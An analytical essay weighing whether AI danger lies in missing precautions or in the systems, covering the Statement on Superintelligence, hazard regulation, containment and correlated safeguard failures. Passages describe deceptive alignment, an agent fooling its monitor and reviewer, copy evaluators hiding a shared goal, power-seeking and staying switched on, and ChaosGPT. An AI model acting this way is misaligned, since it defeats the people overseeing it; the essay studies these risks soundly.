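# Whether AI risk lies in missing safety precautions or in AI systems themselves, and what follows for prohibition

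## The question and the two answers

Many scientists, politicians and public figures believe that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could do catastrophic harm, including causing human extinction, but they disagree about the source of the danger. Some blame developers for not taking safety measures that they could take. Others blame the systems themselves, or one kind of system, and think that no safety measure now available would be enough. The first view is a reason for regulation, and the second is a reason for a ban.

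People of both opinions signed the best-known call for a ban, the *Statement on Superintelligence*. The Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, released it on 22 October 2025. The preamble describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The signatories call for a prohibition on developing it, to stay in place until most scientists agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control. They also want "strong public buy-in" before anyone lifts the prohibition.

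More than 700 people had signed on the day of the launch, according to RTHK's *Over 700 leaders urge caution in super AI race* (2025). The statement's page at the Future of Life Institute later showed 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 that the campaign group Ekō had gathered. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared computer science's Turing Award, both signed. Other signatories agree on little else. *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak* (O'Brien, 2025) also lists Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser, and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck.

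Two of the signatories gave incompatible explanations for signing. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, said the statement was not a ban "in the usual sense" but "simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures" for a technology whose own developers see a significant chance that it will cause human extinction. The actor Stephen Fry called superintelligence "a frontier too far", which would "by definition" result in "a power that we could neither understand nor control". Both remarks come from the institute's press release, Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition on Superintelligence*, which is now dated March 2026, five months after the launch.

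On Russell's account, the prohibition works rather like drug approval, in that developers may go ahead once they have supplied the safety measures. If Fry is right, the prohibition would never end, because nobody will ever meet its safety condition. Scientists cannot sensibly agree that people will control something that is by definition uncontrollable.

Fry's "by definition" skips a step, though, because the statement's definition concerns performance on cognitive tasks and doesn't mention control. Getting from one to the other requires an argument that people cannot control what outthinks them, and someone could dispute its premises. Russell's remark also needs careful reading, because a person can demand adequate safety measures without believing that any exist yet.

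The other signatories fall between these two. Mark Beall warned of superintelligence "without proper safeguards", which suggests that safeguards would help. The historian Yuval Noah Harari expected superintelligence to break "the very operating system of human civilization" and mentioned no safeguard that would prevent this. Bengio wanted scientists to work out how to design AI systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people", which implies that the danger comes from how current systems are designed and that a different design could remove it.

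The institute also polled 2,000 US adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025 and published the results in *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). It found that 73% wanted robust regulation and 5% supported the present course of fast, unregulated development. According to the press release, 64% wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, but according to the poll's own summary, that 64% also includes people who think nobody should ever develop it. The institute reported the two groups separately for "expert-level" AI, which is less advanced. For that kind, 40% wanted a halt until developers could show that the technology was safe and controllable, and 17% wanted it never to be developed. The institute was campaigning for a ban at the time, so the figures deserve some caution.

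### How developers make AI systems, and what the systems can do

Programmers write the instructions that ordinary software follows, whereas developers train today's AI systems on data, in stages that *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026). Developers start with a neural network, which is made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. They feed it billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. When the network makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections, called weights, so that the network does better. This stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The developers then refine the model, for instance by rewarding outputs that human raters prefer and penalising the rest. Finally, they build it into a product, often with filters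 that block harmful requests or answers.

Nobody writes down, at any of these stages, what the system will do in each situation. The developers can inspect every weight and still not know why the system gave a particular answer. Bengio and colleagues say that the inner workings of models "remain poorly understood". They also say that tests before release do not reliably predict how a system will behave afterwards, and that models now distinguish tests from real use more often. Developers therefore have to train restraint into a model, build a barrier around it or limit what people may do with it, since they cannot simply add a line of code that forbids harm.

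By late 2026 the strongest AI systems work as agents, carrying out long tasks with little supervision. They often finish software work that would take a skilled person a day or more. A year earlier, Bengio and colleagues could confirm only that agents completed some programming tasks of about half an hour. In mathematics, AI systems reached gold-medal standard on olympiad problems in 2025, and newer systems solve famous open problems. AI also does a growing share of AI research. In September 2026, Hinton, Bengio and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic warned that automating this research could trigger an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which AI systems build ever better successors (Stan, 2026, *The window for action may close*). Nobody has yet built a superintelligence in the statement's sense.

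Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals that its makers or users intend. Training can fail to achieve this because it reinforces whatever behaviour earned the reward, which may only resemble what the developers wanted. An aligned system can still cause harm if its user intends harm.

Definitions of superintelligence vary, but most describe AI that greatly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The statement uses "essentially all", while its press release uses "most". An AI system that greatly outperformed every human at three-quarters of cognitive tasks and failed at the rest would be a superintelligence under the press release's wording but not under the statement's, so anyone drafting a law would have to choose between them.

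### The precautions view and the systems view

A precaution, or safety measure, is anything people do to a system, its surroundings or its use that makes harm less likely or less severe.

The *precautions view* is that AI is dangerous because people fail to take available safety measures, so taking them would make the risk acceptable.

The *systems view* is that AI, or some kind of AI, stays unacceptably dangerous under every precaution available.

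The two answers cannot both be true of the same system at the same time, though both can be false if the system is already acceptably safe. A person can also hold one view of one kind of AI and the other view of another kind, as several signatories seem to. The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore wants people to rapidly develop AI tools for curing diseases, but he rejects "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control".

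The word "available" limits Moore's claim to what people know now, which research could change. Browne (2026), a commentary by the former British defence secretary Des Browne for the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, describes a technology that "no one can control", which could mean that no one can control it now or that no one ever will. The systems view needs only the weaker claim about the present, which could be true in 2026 and false in 2046 if someone invents a precaution that works. Fry's remark, taken literally, commits him to the stronger claim that no such invention is possible.

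Some evidence suggests that people disagree about AI risk more because of their beliefs about how the technology behaves than because of their values. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down what guests said about AI risk in 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast into premises and conclusions. They paired optimistic and pessimistic conclusions about existential risk, the danger of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, and found 7,526 pairs that contradicted each other. They then traced each contradiction to its root. Disagreements over cause and effect made up 40% of the roots, disagreements over forecasts 26%, and disagreements over values 11%.

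In one of their pairs, Koçak and colleagues set the AI researcher Yann LeCun against the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Both treat extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually, with countermeasures keeping up as they have for earlier technologies. Yampolskiy thinks permanent control of a superintelligence is as impossible as a perpetual motion machine, because it would take hugely complex software that never fails, and because extinction leaves no second try. The underlying tension, which Koçak and colleagues call "Design versus Emergence", is whether AI is an artefact its makers can anticipate and control or a process that develops in ways they can't foresee.

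The study's optimists and pessimists match the precautions and systems views only roughly, because people who hold either view are worried about AI. Podcast guests are also not a representative sample of experts. The same tension still applies to the two views, because makers can work out which precautions their system needs if they can foresee how it might fail, but not otherwise.

### The third answer: how people use AI

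Some people place the danger in applications of AI, rather than in missing precautions or the systems themselves. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded the online teaching company DeepLearning.AI, takes this view in *The Difference Between “AI Safety” and “Responsible AI”* (2025), written during an international AI summit in Paris that February. Ng argues that AI is a general-purpose technology and so "is neither safe nor unsafe"; only applications of it can be. Ng compares AI to a laptop, which people can put to good or bad uses, and considers the idea of "laptop safety" obviously flawed. Ng does want to stamp out harmful applications, including deepfake pornography that shows real people without their consent.

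Ng also concedes that safety sometimes depends on how a thing is built. An unsafe aeroplane may well crash "even in the hands of an attentive and skilled pilot". So the argument depends on AI being like the laptop rather than the aeroplane, which Ng supports by saying that AI has many applications. That reason is weak, because the number of things a machine can do does not determine whether it fails in careful hands. Ng's own list of harmful applications includes potentially unsafe medical diagnoses, where the doctor may be using the system exactly as its maker intended and the error comes from the system.

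Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks (harms from wide adoption, such as lost jobs). Ng's answer works well for malicious use but is little help with malfunctions, and it helps less as agents work for longer without a person watching.

In practice the use answer overlaps with the precautions view, because a restriction on use is a precaution. The two differ on the duties of the underlying model's developer. Under the precautions view, the developer may have to change the model or withhold it until the change is made. Ng places the duty on whoever builds or uses a harmful application, and he considers a prohibition on superintelligence about as sensible as a prohibition on very fast laptops.

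### Pauses, conditional prohibitions and permanent prohibitions

A pause stops an activity for a limited time. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. O'Brien recalls that no major company complied. A conditional prohibition lasts until stated conditions hold, such as proof of safety. The Statement on Superintelligence asks for a prohibition of this kind. A permanent prohibition has no condition for lifting it. US senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill for a permanent ban on superintelligence in September 2026, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

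The three also differ in what they would stop. In the blog post *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a signatory, contrasts the statement with the 2023 letter, which would have immediately halted the next generation of models. He reads the statement as covering only work with a substantial chance of producing superintelligence, and as leaving ordinary AI development alone.

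Dean Ball, a policy analyst and former White House adviser on AI, objected more to a conditional prohibition than to an unconditional one, even though the conditional version seems milder. In an exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces, Ball said he would have stayed silent about a plain "we shouldn't do this ever". He objected to "until proven safe" because he could not see how existing research would proceed under such a rule. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, was surprised, because he had assumed the condition was meant to win over people like Ball.

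Ball has a point. A permanent ban needs a definition of what is forbidden and a means of enforcement. A conditional ban also needs a judge, a standard of evidence and a legal way to do the research that might meet that standard. If the standard is strict proof, the research may never meet it, and the ban would then be permanent in practice. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone can ever prove a superintelligence safe, and would settle for an acceptably low risk, as people do with most things. The statement asks for scientific consensus, which is a looser standard than proof. It also demands public buy-in, so the ban could stay in force even if every scientist thought the technology safe.

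Which of these rules makes sense depends largely on where the danger lies. If it comes from a missing precaution, a law can require somebody to supply the precaution, and the public then gets the technology at a risk it can accept. If the danger is in the system itself, no duty of care removes it, and the only way to avoid it is not to build the system, at least until somebody finds a precaution that works. A government that misjudges where the danger lies may ban a system that ordinary precautions would have made acceptable, and lose its benefits. Or it may require precautions for a system that stays dangerous under all of them, and so allow a catastrophe.

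## Hazard, precaution and the risk that remains

The two views differ on a factual question, how much danger would remain after people had taken every precaution they could. Stating that question exactly requires a few terms from engineering and disaster research.

ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), from two international standards bodies, defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm" and risk as the probability of a harm together with its severity. EFSA's *Hazard vs. Risk*, a page by the European Union's food safety agency, gives the example that a shark in the sea is a hazard and swimming with it is a risk. EFSA counts only the likelihood of harm, as does *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024), a long study written mostly at Google DeepMind. Likelihood is enough for comparing two chances of the same accident, but the possible harms from AI range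 from a badly scheduled meeting to human extinction, so severity has to count too.

Disaster researchers divide risk further. PreventionWeb's *Understanding disaster risk*, a United Nations guide, describes disaster risk as the result of a hazard combined with exposure and vulnerability. A volcano is a hazard. Houses on its slopes are exposed, and those with weak roofs are also vulnerable, because falling ash can bring the roofs down. Moving the houses or strengthening the roofs lowers the risk without changing the volcano.

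The same terms apply to an AI system that can break into computers. The system's skill is the hazard, the computers it can reach are exposed, and the ones with unpatched software are vulnerable. A volcano stays where it is, but an AI assistant with the wrong goal might increase people's exposure to it by its own actions. Gabriel and colleagues explain that money, energy and staying switched on help with almost any goal, so such an assistant might seek all of them.

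Calling superintelligence a hazard therefore does little to settle the dispute, since people on both sides do so. They disagree about the residual risk, the risk that remains after precautions. Requiring that risk to be zero is the wrong standard, because ISO/IEC define safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable and note that every product leaves some residual risk.

### Rules about hazards and rules about risks

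Lawmakers can base a rule on a hazard or on a risk, and the two can give opposite answers about the same product. This happened in the European Union with trimethylbenzoyl diphenylphosphine oxide (TPO), an ingredient of nail gels that harden under ultraviolet light. The EU's Scientific Committee on Consumer Safety (SCCS) assessed TPO as people use it and concluded in *Trimethylbenzoyl diphenylphosphine oxide (TPO)* (2014) that it is safe in nail products at concentrations of up to 5%, although it is a moderate skin sensitiser.

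The EU later put TPO in a stricter class of substances that can harm reproduction. That classification is based on what a substance can do, regardless of the dose a customer receives. According to the European Commission's *Q&A* (2025), EU law automatically bans substances in this class from cosmetics on the day the classification takes effect, which for TPO was 1 September 2025. Salons could then no longer use TPO gel on clients, even from bottles they had already bought, but customers could keep using their own at home.

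The Commission also addressed gel that has fully hardened and exposes nobody to TPO. It replied that the committee's earlier opinions no longer applied and that the product could be allowed only under an exemption. An applicant would have to show that no alternative existed and that the exposure was known, and then obtain a new favourable opinion from the committee. Nobody had applied before the EU adopted the ban, so the committee had not been asked to reassess nail gel, and the ban doesn't show that it was wrong.

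ChemSec, a group that campaigns against hazardous chemicals, makes a serious argument for deciding this way in *Hazard and risk in EU chemicals legislation* (2026). To calculate a risk, regulators need to know how much of a substance reaches people and how much is safe, and often they can't establish a safe level. Removing the hazard also removes the exposure, so regulators don't have to do the calculation. ChemSec accepts that risk assessment might be useful in a sealed-off setting where people know all the routes of exposure.

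The Statement on Superintelligence combines the two approaches. Its prohibition applies to AI based on what it can do, regardless of safeguards, but one condition for lifting the prohibition is agreement that developers can proceed safely. A person can therefore support a ban triggered by hazard without accepting the systems view. They may suspect that good precautions exist and still want a ban, because nobody can measure how exposed people would be to a superintelligence. As with nail gel, the drawback is that a rule that ignores exposure will sometimes forbid things that would have done little harm.

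### Covering a dangerous tendency or removing it

People who place the danger "in the systems themselves" often seem to mean a tendency, something a system would do if it had the opportunity. Philosophers call such tendencies dispositions, and their usual example is fragility. A glass can be fragile even if nobody ever strikes it. The obvious definition of its fragility is that it *would* break if someone struck it.

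The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) gives a counterexample from Mark Johnston and Alexander Bird. Suppose someone wraps the glass in packing material. It would now survive a blow, yet most people would still call it fragile. The packing blocks the process by which a blow would break the glass, but leaves the glass itself unchanged. The philosopher C. B. Martin imagined a device that instead removes the dangerous tendency itself. It is attached to a live electrical wire, senses when a conductor is about to touch the wire, and makes the wire dead at that moment.

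Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen reject the usual verdict on the glass. They hold that the packed glass is no longer disposed to break when struck, only to break when struck without its packing. One reply is that a thing's dispositions depend only on what it is like in itself. Since an exact copy of the glass with no packing is plainly fragile, the packed glass must be fragile too.

Everyone in this debate agrees about what will happen to the packed glass. Similarly, two people could agree on exactly what an AI system would do inside and outside its confinement, and still disagree about the slogan that AI is "inherently dangerous". A regulator can ignore that disagreement, but needs to know how likely the confinement is to hold, and whether anyone can build a system that would do less harm if it didn't.

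Containment and alignment are both precautions against harm from AI. To contain a system, developers can cut it off from the internet, limit its permissions, filter its outputs and have people or other software watch what it does. Alignment is an attempt to change the system itself so that it has no tendency to work against its makers' intentions. Evidence of a dangerous tendency is therefore not enough to show that the risk lies in AI systems themselves, since developers might be able to contain the tendency or train it away.

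Developers may also be unable to tell which of the two they have done. In one training method, they search for inputs that make a system fail and then train the system on those inputs. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, cite an experiment in which this search uncovered failures that random testing would almost never have found. They still call the method "only an engineered safety measure", because nobody knows how the system behaves across all the inputs it could receive. Gabriel and colleagues describe a worse possibility, known as deceptive alignment, in which a system with a goal of its own works out that it will do best by earning its rewards during training and pursuing that goal after release. Its developers would believe that training had removed the tendency when it had only hidden it.

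Containment protects people only while it stays in place. If someone steals a model's weights, the stolen copy runs without the company's filters and monitors.

Sometimes the trouble comes from outside the object. The philosopher David Lewis imagined a "Hater of Styrofoam" who hears someone strike a styrofoam dish and tears it apart. The dish would break if struck, but it isn't fragile. Gabriel and colleagues recall ChaosGPT, an AI agent that an anonymous user set up with the goal of destroying humanity, perhaps as a joke. It first searched the web for weapons of mass destruction. They attribute its behaviour initially to the user, which makes it a good case for Andrew Ng's view that the danger lies in how people apply AI. It is less clear where the danger lies when anyone can turn a system to such a purpose with a few lines of text, but the system would need some safeguards, as would a dish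 that strangers could break that easily.

### A test for where the risk lies

Residual risk gives a way to compare the two views without deciding what a system is like in itself. Choose an AI system, a date and a limit on cost. Consider every combination of precautions that people could take at that date and within that cost, and estimate the risk that each would leave. Call the lowest of these risks *B*, for best. Call the present risk *N*, for now, and the highest acceptable risk *L*, for limit. There are three possible results when the present risk is too high:

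- If *B* is no higher than *L*, the risk lies in missing precautions. People could make the system acceptably safe and have not done so.
- If *B* is higher than *L*, the risk lies in the system. Even the best precautions leave too much of it.
- If nobody knows whether *B* is above or below *L*, nobody has established either view.

When *N* is already below *L*, neither view is true of the system.

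The test should count only precautions that leave the system built and doing useful work. If "never build it" counted as a precaution, the lowest residual risk from any system would be zero, and the systems view could never be true of any system. The same would happen if locking a superintelligence in a vault and switching it off counted.

The test concerns combinations because precautions can interfere with one another. ISO/IEC warn designers against reducing one risk in a way that creates another. During the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, two pressure gauges gave conflicting readings, which left the operators more confused. Williams and Yampolskiy, who cite this example, think that a tool for explaining an AI system's failures could also add to confusion if its explanations were misleading.

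The answer can change while the AI system stays the same. Suppose the present risk of some catastrophe is 5% a year. This figure and the others here are invented.

| Assumptions | Lowest residual risk | Highest acceptable risk | Where the risk lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.5% | 1% | Missing precautions |
| Society accepts less risk | 0.5% | 0.1% | The system |
| Developers can spend less | 2% | 1% | The system |
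| Society accepts less risk, but researchers have invented a better precaution | 0.05% | 0.1% | Missing precautions |
| Only precautions that developers are likely to adopt count | 3% | 1% | The system |

Two people can therefore agree on every technical fact and still disagree about where the risk lies, because one accepts a 1% risk and the other doesn't. Engineering cannot settle this disagreement. ISO/IEC describe tolerable risk as the level that people accept in a given context, "based on the current values of society". They also want standards bodies to review the level as knowledge and technology advance, since an improvement once too expensive may become affordable.

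The last row of the table depends on what "available" means. Developers may know how to take a precaution and be able to afford it, yet be unlikely to take it because a competitor is about to release a product. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) collects examples from other industries. Boeing, under business pressure, suppressed many of the safety activities around a new subsystem in its 737 MAX-8, and fatal crashes followed. The US Navy cut safety-critical work from an overhaul of the submarine *Scorpion* to return it to service sooner, and later lost it.

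On the precautions view, people are to blame for not taking available measures. This makes sense only if "available" means possible. If a measure counted as available only when people were likely to take it, almost nobody would be to blame. But a government choosing a law needs to know which precautions developers would take under that law. A precaution that is possible but unenforceable doesn't help the government much, even though it counts in favour of the precautions view.

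"System" is also ambiguous. Kroll and colleagues use "AI system" for the model together with the people, companies and incentives around it. They reject talk of risk "from AI" because, in their view, harm comes from the way all these parts interact. A reckless company is therefore part of the system in their sense. In the dispute over prohibition, "system" means the AI alone, so a reckless company counts as a missing precaution if somebody could make it careful. Their objection is still a useful reminder that nobody can estimate a model's residual risk without specifying who is running it and what it is connected to.

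For the most advanced AI, *B* may well be unknown. In one established method of estimating risk, described by Gabriel and colleagues, engineers list the ways each component could fail and score each failure for severity, likelihood and the chance of detecting it. In another, they model how the components interact, since accidents can happen even when every part works. Such methods suit software whose controls people wrote explicitly. Engineers cannot interpret a neural network's weights, so they struggle to check that their list of failures is complete. Not knowing *B* may be a reason for a ban, even though it is no evidence that *B* is high. ChemSec gives much the same grounds for banning chemicals whose exposure nobody can assess.

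### When safeguards fail together

Estimates of residual risk often go wrong in one particular way. Suppose that a developer protects an AI agent with a software monitor, an isolated computing environment and a human reviewer. Each of them normally fails to stop one dangerous action in ten. If the failures are independent, all three fail together with probability

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001,

or once in 1,000 dangerous actions.

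Now suppose that there is also a 2% chance of something that defeats all three at once. Perhaps the agent has found a way to make harmful code look harmless, and it fools the monitor and the reviewer while slipping through a gap in the isolation that nobody thought to close. The other 98% of the time, the safeguards fail independently as before. The chance that all three fail is now

0.02 + (0.98 × 0.001) = 0.02098,

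or about 2.1%. About 21 dangerous actions in 1,000 get through, where the first calculation allowed one.

The shared cause now accounts for about 95% of the failures, so adding more safeguards of the same sort hardly helps. A fourth, also failing one time in ten, would lower the total from 2.1% to 2.0%, while halving the chance of the shared cause would lower it to 1.1%. If the limit were 1% and these three safeguards were the best available, the risk would lie in missing precautions under the first calculation and in the system under the second. The dispute would then depend on the 2% chance of the shared cause, and people rarely measure that kind of number.

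Kroll and colleagues say that organisations often estimate risk by multiplying the failure probabilities of individual components, after assuming that each is low, and then ignore the result because it is so small. AI developers could easily make the same mistake, since many of them rely on *defence in depth*, using several imperfect protections so that some will hold if others fail. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares seven alignment techniques against seven conditions in which a technique might fail, to see how far their failures overlap. If all the techniques failed under exactly the same conditions, using all seven would be no safer than using one.

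Some proposals for overseeing AI would deliberately create a shared cause of failure. Gabriel and colleagues discuss using one AI system to help people evaluate another. If the two are copies, the evaluator has access to the same information and ways of reasoning as the system it checks, so it may notice when that system is deceptive. But copies are likely to share blind spots, and an evaluator with the same hidden goal might not report it.

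### Removing the hazard first

Safeguards can fail, alone or together, so safety engineers prefer to have no hazard at all. *Hierarchy of Controls*, from the CDC, the US public health agency, ranks five ways of protecting workers. *Elimination*, such as no longer using a toxic chemical, comes first "because no exposure can occur". *Substitution*, or using something safer, is second. Next are *engineering controls*, such as barriers and ventilation, which keep the hazard away from workers, and then *administrative controls*, such as training and shorter shifts, which reduce their contact with it. *Protective equipment*, such as gloves, comes last. The lower-ranked measures depend on people applying them correctly every day.

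The order carries over to AI fairly well. Elimination would mean not building a dangerous system, and substitution would mean building a safer kind of AI that does the same job. Containment is an engineering control, and rules about which employees may use a model are administrative controls. The closest equivalent to gloves is probably what the rest of society does to protect itself, such as patching software before an AI system can attack it.

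CDC adds that elimination and substitution can be the hardest measures to add to an existing process, but may be the simplest and cheapest at the design stage. This favours deciding about superintelligence early, while no hospital or power grid depends on it.

The chemical engineer Trevor Kletz argued for removing hazards in a 1977 lecture called "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak". In 1974, a cloud of vapour had leaked from a chemical plant at Flixborough in England and exploded. Kletz's explanation in *Inherently Safer Plants* begins with the plant's inefficiency. Little of the raw material reacted on each pass, so most of it had to be recirculated repeatedly, and the plant held a large stock of hot, flammable liquid. The chemical that leaked at Bhopal in India in 1984 was an intermediate product that was "convenient but not essential to store". After the disaster, many companies drastically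 cut their own stocks of it, which they could have done before.

Engineers call this approach *inherently safer design*. Kletz distinguishes it from protection added afterwards, using fire as the example. A water spray has to come on when needed, and its valves may stick. Fire insulation doesn't need switching on, but it can fall off, or workers can remove it for maintenance and forget to put it back. Using a material that doesn't burn avoids both problems. ISO/IEC also put inherently safe design ahead of guards, because even well-designed guards "can fail or be violated".

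By these standards, people who want to stop the development of superintelligence are proposing the option that engineers should consider first, though they are sometimes accused of giving up on engineering. But considering it first doesn't oblige anyone to choose it. *Inherently Safer Design* (Hendershot, 2012), an article for the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), quotes what Kletz wrote in 1978 about plants with large stocks of hazardous material: "I do not, of course, suggest that there should be any ban". Kletz took the precautions view of chemicals. He expected that alternatives would take time and often prove impossible, and was sure that good design and operation could keep the large stocks under control.

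Hendershot also explains why engineers sometimes have to keep a hazard. Petrol is both dangerous and useful because it burns, so no refinery can make a harmless version. The same may be true of superintelligence. If the hazard is the ability to outthink people, no design can remove it and still deliver what the developers are trying to build, so the choice is to control that ability or do without it. But if the hazard is that the system might have the wrong goals, successful alignment could remove it and leave the ability intact.

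Kletz's question of how much hazardous material a plant needs is useful in either case. Johnnie Moore, who wants disease-curing tools without smarter-than-human machines, is in effect asking it about AI. If narrower tools can find the cures, superintelligence is convenient but not essential, like the stock at Bhopal. If they can't, doing without it would mean that people die of diseases it could have cured, and those deaths would have to be weighed against the risk.

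## Whether a missing precaution can be the cause

Saying that an AI accident happened because a safeguard was missing treats an absence as a cause. People ordinarily accept explanations like "The plants died because the gardener didn't water them," but philosophers have struggled to say what makes them true. This difficulty matters here because supporters of the precautions view and the systems view often name different causes for the same accident.

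### The gardener and everyone else

Suppose a gardener whose job is to water some plants goes to the seaside instead, and the plants die. They would have lived if the gardener had watered them, but also if the neighbours, the postman or the prime minister had. If failing to do something causes a harm whenever doing it would have prevented the harm, then the prime minister's failure to water the plants also caused their death.

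The obvious reply, that watering the plants was the gardener's job, is about what people owe one another. That obligation made no difference to the soil, and it would be strange if an employment contract could determine what causes what.

Every event depends on many conditions. A house fire needs oxygen as much as it needs a dropped cigarette, but no investigator reports that oxygen caused the fire. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued that people call a condition a cause if it is a deliberate human act or a departure from the normal course of things, and treat the rest as background. When plants die for lack of water, the gardener's failure to water them is a cause because the gardener normally does it, but the neighbours' failure is background because people don't normally water other people's plants.

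What counts as normal can depend on who is asking. In one of their examples, a man with a stomach ulcer eats parsnips and gets indigestion. His wife blames the parsnips, because he always has the ulcer but rarely eats parsnips. His doctor blames the ulcer, because most people can eat parsnips without trouble. They can agree on everything that happened in his stomach and still name different causes.

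Christopher Hitchcock and Joshua Knobe, in *Cause and Norm* (2009), explained why people might think this way. People look for a cause by imagining how events could have gone differently, and they more readily imagine an abnormal thing put right than a normal thing gone wrong. Knobe and Ben Fraser had tested this with a story about a university receptionist who runs out of pens after an administrative assistant and a professor each take one. The department's rules let assistants take pens but not professors. Readers tended to say that the professor caused the problem and the assistant didn't, although both did the same thing. Hitchcock and Knobe described a similar case in which a machine short-circuits because two wires touch its battery, when only one of them is supposed to. People picked the wire that was out of place, so the effect doesn't depend on anyone having behaved badly. Hitchcock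 and Knobe regard the habit as sensible, because people usually look for a cause in order to fix something, and whatever is out of order is usually the best thing to fix.

Some philosophers deny that absences cause anything. Helen Beebee argued in *Causing and Nothingness* (2004) that causation relates events, and that a gardener's failure to water plants is the absence of an event. On this view, the plants died from what happened inside their cells as they dried out. Mentioning the gardener still helps explain the death, because it tells people that nothing interrupted the drying. David Lewis instead accepted that everybody's failure to water the plants was a cause. He thought people leave most such causes out because mentioning them would be pointless or misleading.

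The precautions view is compatible with any of these theories. It requires only that the harm would not have happened if the developer had taken an available measure, and all the theories are consistent with the similar claim that the plants would have lived if someone had watered them. Beebee's followers can accept the claim about the developer without calling the missing measure a cause. But none of the theories shows that the missing measure was *the* cause and the system only a background condition.

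### Two conditions for one harm

Imagine an AI agent that will break into other computers unless something stops it. A monitor would stop it, but the developer has switched the monitor off. The agent's tendency and the missing monitor were both necessary for the break-in.

Someone who thinks developers should run monitors will probably name the missing monitor as the cause, while someone who thinks nobody should build such agents will name the agent. Both are choosing between two necessary conditions based on what they already think developers should have done, so neither can use that choice as evidence for a rule about what developers should do.

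Hart and Honoré also give the example of a famine, which a peasant may blame on drought while an international food agency blames the government for failing to build up reserves. Disaster researchers side with the agency, and often say that there are no natural disasters, only natural hazards that meet unprepared people. *Taking the Naturalness out of Natural Disasters* (1976), by Phil O'Keefe, Ken Westgate and Ben Wisner, argued for this view. Jean-Jacques Rousseau had already made the point about the Lisbon earthquake of 1755, remarking that nature had not built the city's thousands of tall houses.

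The saying is good advice about earthquakes because people can strengthen houses but cannot prevent earthquakes. It applies poorly to AI because people create the hazard as well as the safeguards. A developer can add a safeguard or leave the system unbuilt, so treating the system as a background condition, like the movement of the Earth's crust, assumes that somebody was going to build it anyway.

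Courts still have to choose, and they do it partly by considering the purpose of the law in question. In *Empress Car Company (Abertillery) Ltd v National Rivers Authority*, a 1998 House of Lords case, a company kept a diesel tank in a yard that drained into a river. The tank's tap had no lock, according to Estates Gazette's summary, and an unknown person opened it one night in March 1995. The company argued that the stranger had caused the pollution, but the Lords upheld the company's conviction for causing it. Lord Hoffmann gave the example of a man who leaves a radio in his car overnight and has it stolen. A court trying the thief would say that the thief caused the loss. The man's wife, who has seen this happen before, may reasonably say that her husband did. Both are right because they are answering different questions about responsibility.

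Duty also helps determine which omissions count as causes. Under the criminal law that *Liability for Manslaughter by Omission* criticises, a bystander who could foresee a drug user's death may escape liability if their relationship carries no duty to act. The prime minister has the same defence in the case of the plants, but a developer who builds and runs an AI system could hardly use it.

It can also be hard to prove that an omission caused a death. Ceon Broughton failed to get medical help for his girlfriend, who died after taking a drug he gave her at a festival, and a jury convicted him of manslaughter. An expert put her chance of surviving with prompt help at 90%. The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction in 2020 because this left room for reasonable doubt about whether his failure had made the difference. *Causation in homicide* (2024) argues that judging how significant an omission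 was inevitably involves policy and morality. But one part of the question in Broughton's case, whether she would have lived with prompt help, was plainly factual.

Deciding who is legally liable for a harm does little to establish whether an AI system is too dangerous to build. *Omissions, Non-Interventions and Causation* (Stark, 2025) discusses the legal theorist Andrew Simester's view that one person's failure to prevent a harm cannot relieve another person who directly caused it of responsibility. A burglar, for example, is still responsible if the shop had no alarm. But a court cannot imprison an AI agent, so when an agent commits the burglary, the court has to look for a connected person or company to hold responsible. A developer who left out a safeguard would be a natural choice, even if no safeguard could have made the next agent safe.

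### Foreseeable harm from unpredictable systems

Courts usually hold careless people responsible only for foreseeable harm, meaning harm of a kind that a reasonable person in their position would expect. The exact course of events doesn't have to be foreseeable. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers left an open manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A boy took a lamp to explore, it fell into the hole, and an explosion burned him badly. The House of Lords held that it was enough that a child might foreseeably be burned by a paraffin lamp, even though the explosion was unforeseeable.

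A year later, in *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing*, the Court of Appeal reached the opposite result. A cover slid into a bath of very hot liquid, where an unforeseen chemical reaction made the liquid erupt and burn a worker. The employer could have expected a splash, but the court treated the eruption as a different kind of accident. The two decisions are hard to reconcile, and they show that the result depends heavily on how broadly a court describes the "kind" of harm.

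AI developers face this problem in an extreme form, because their systems often surprise them. If the kind of harm was predictable, a developer's failure to imagine the exact course of events is no excuse. A long record of surprises also makes further surprises foreseeable. But if the kind of harm is defined as broadly as "the system does something bad", every harm is foreseeable, and the developer learns nothing about what to do.

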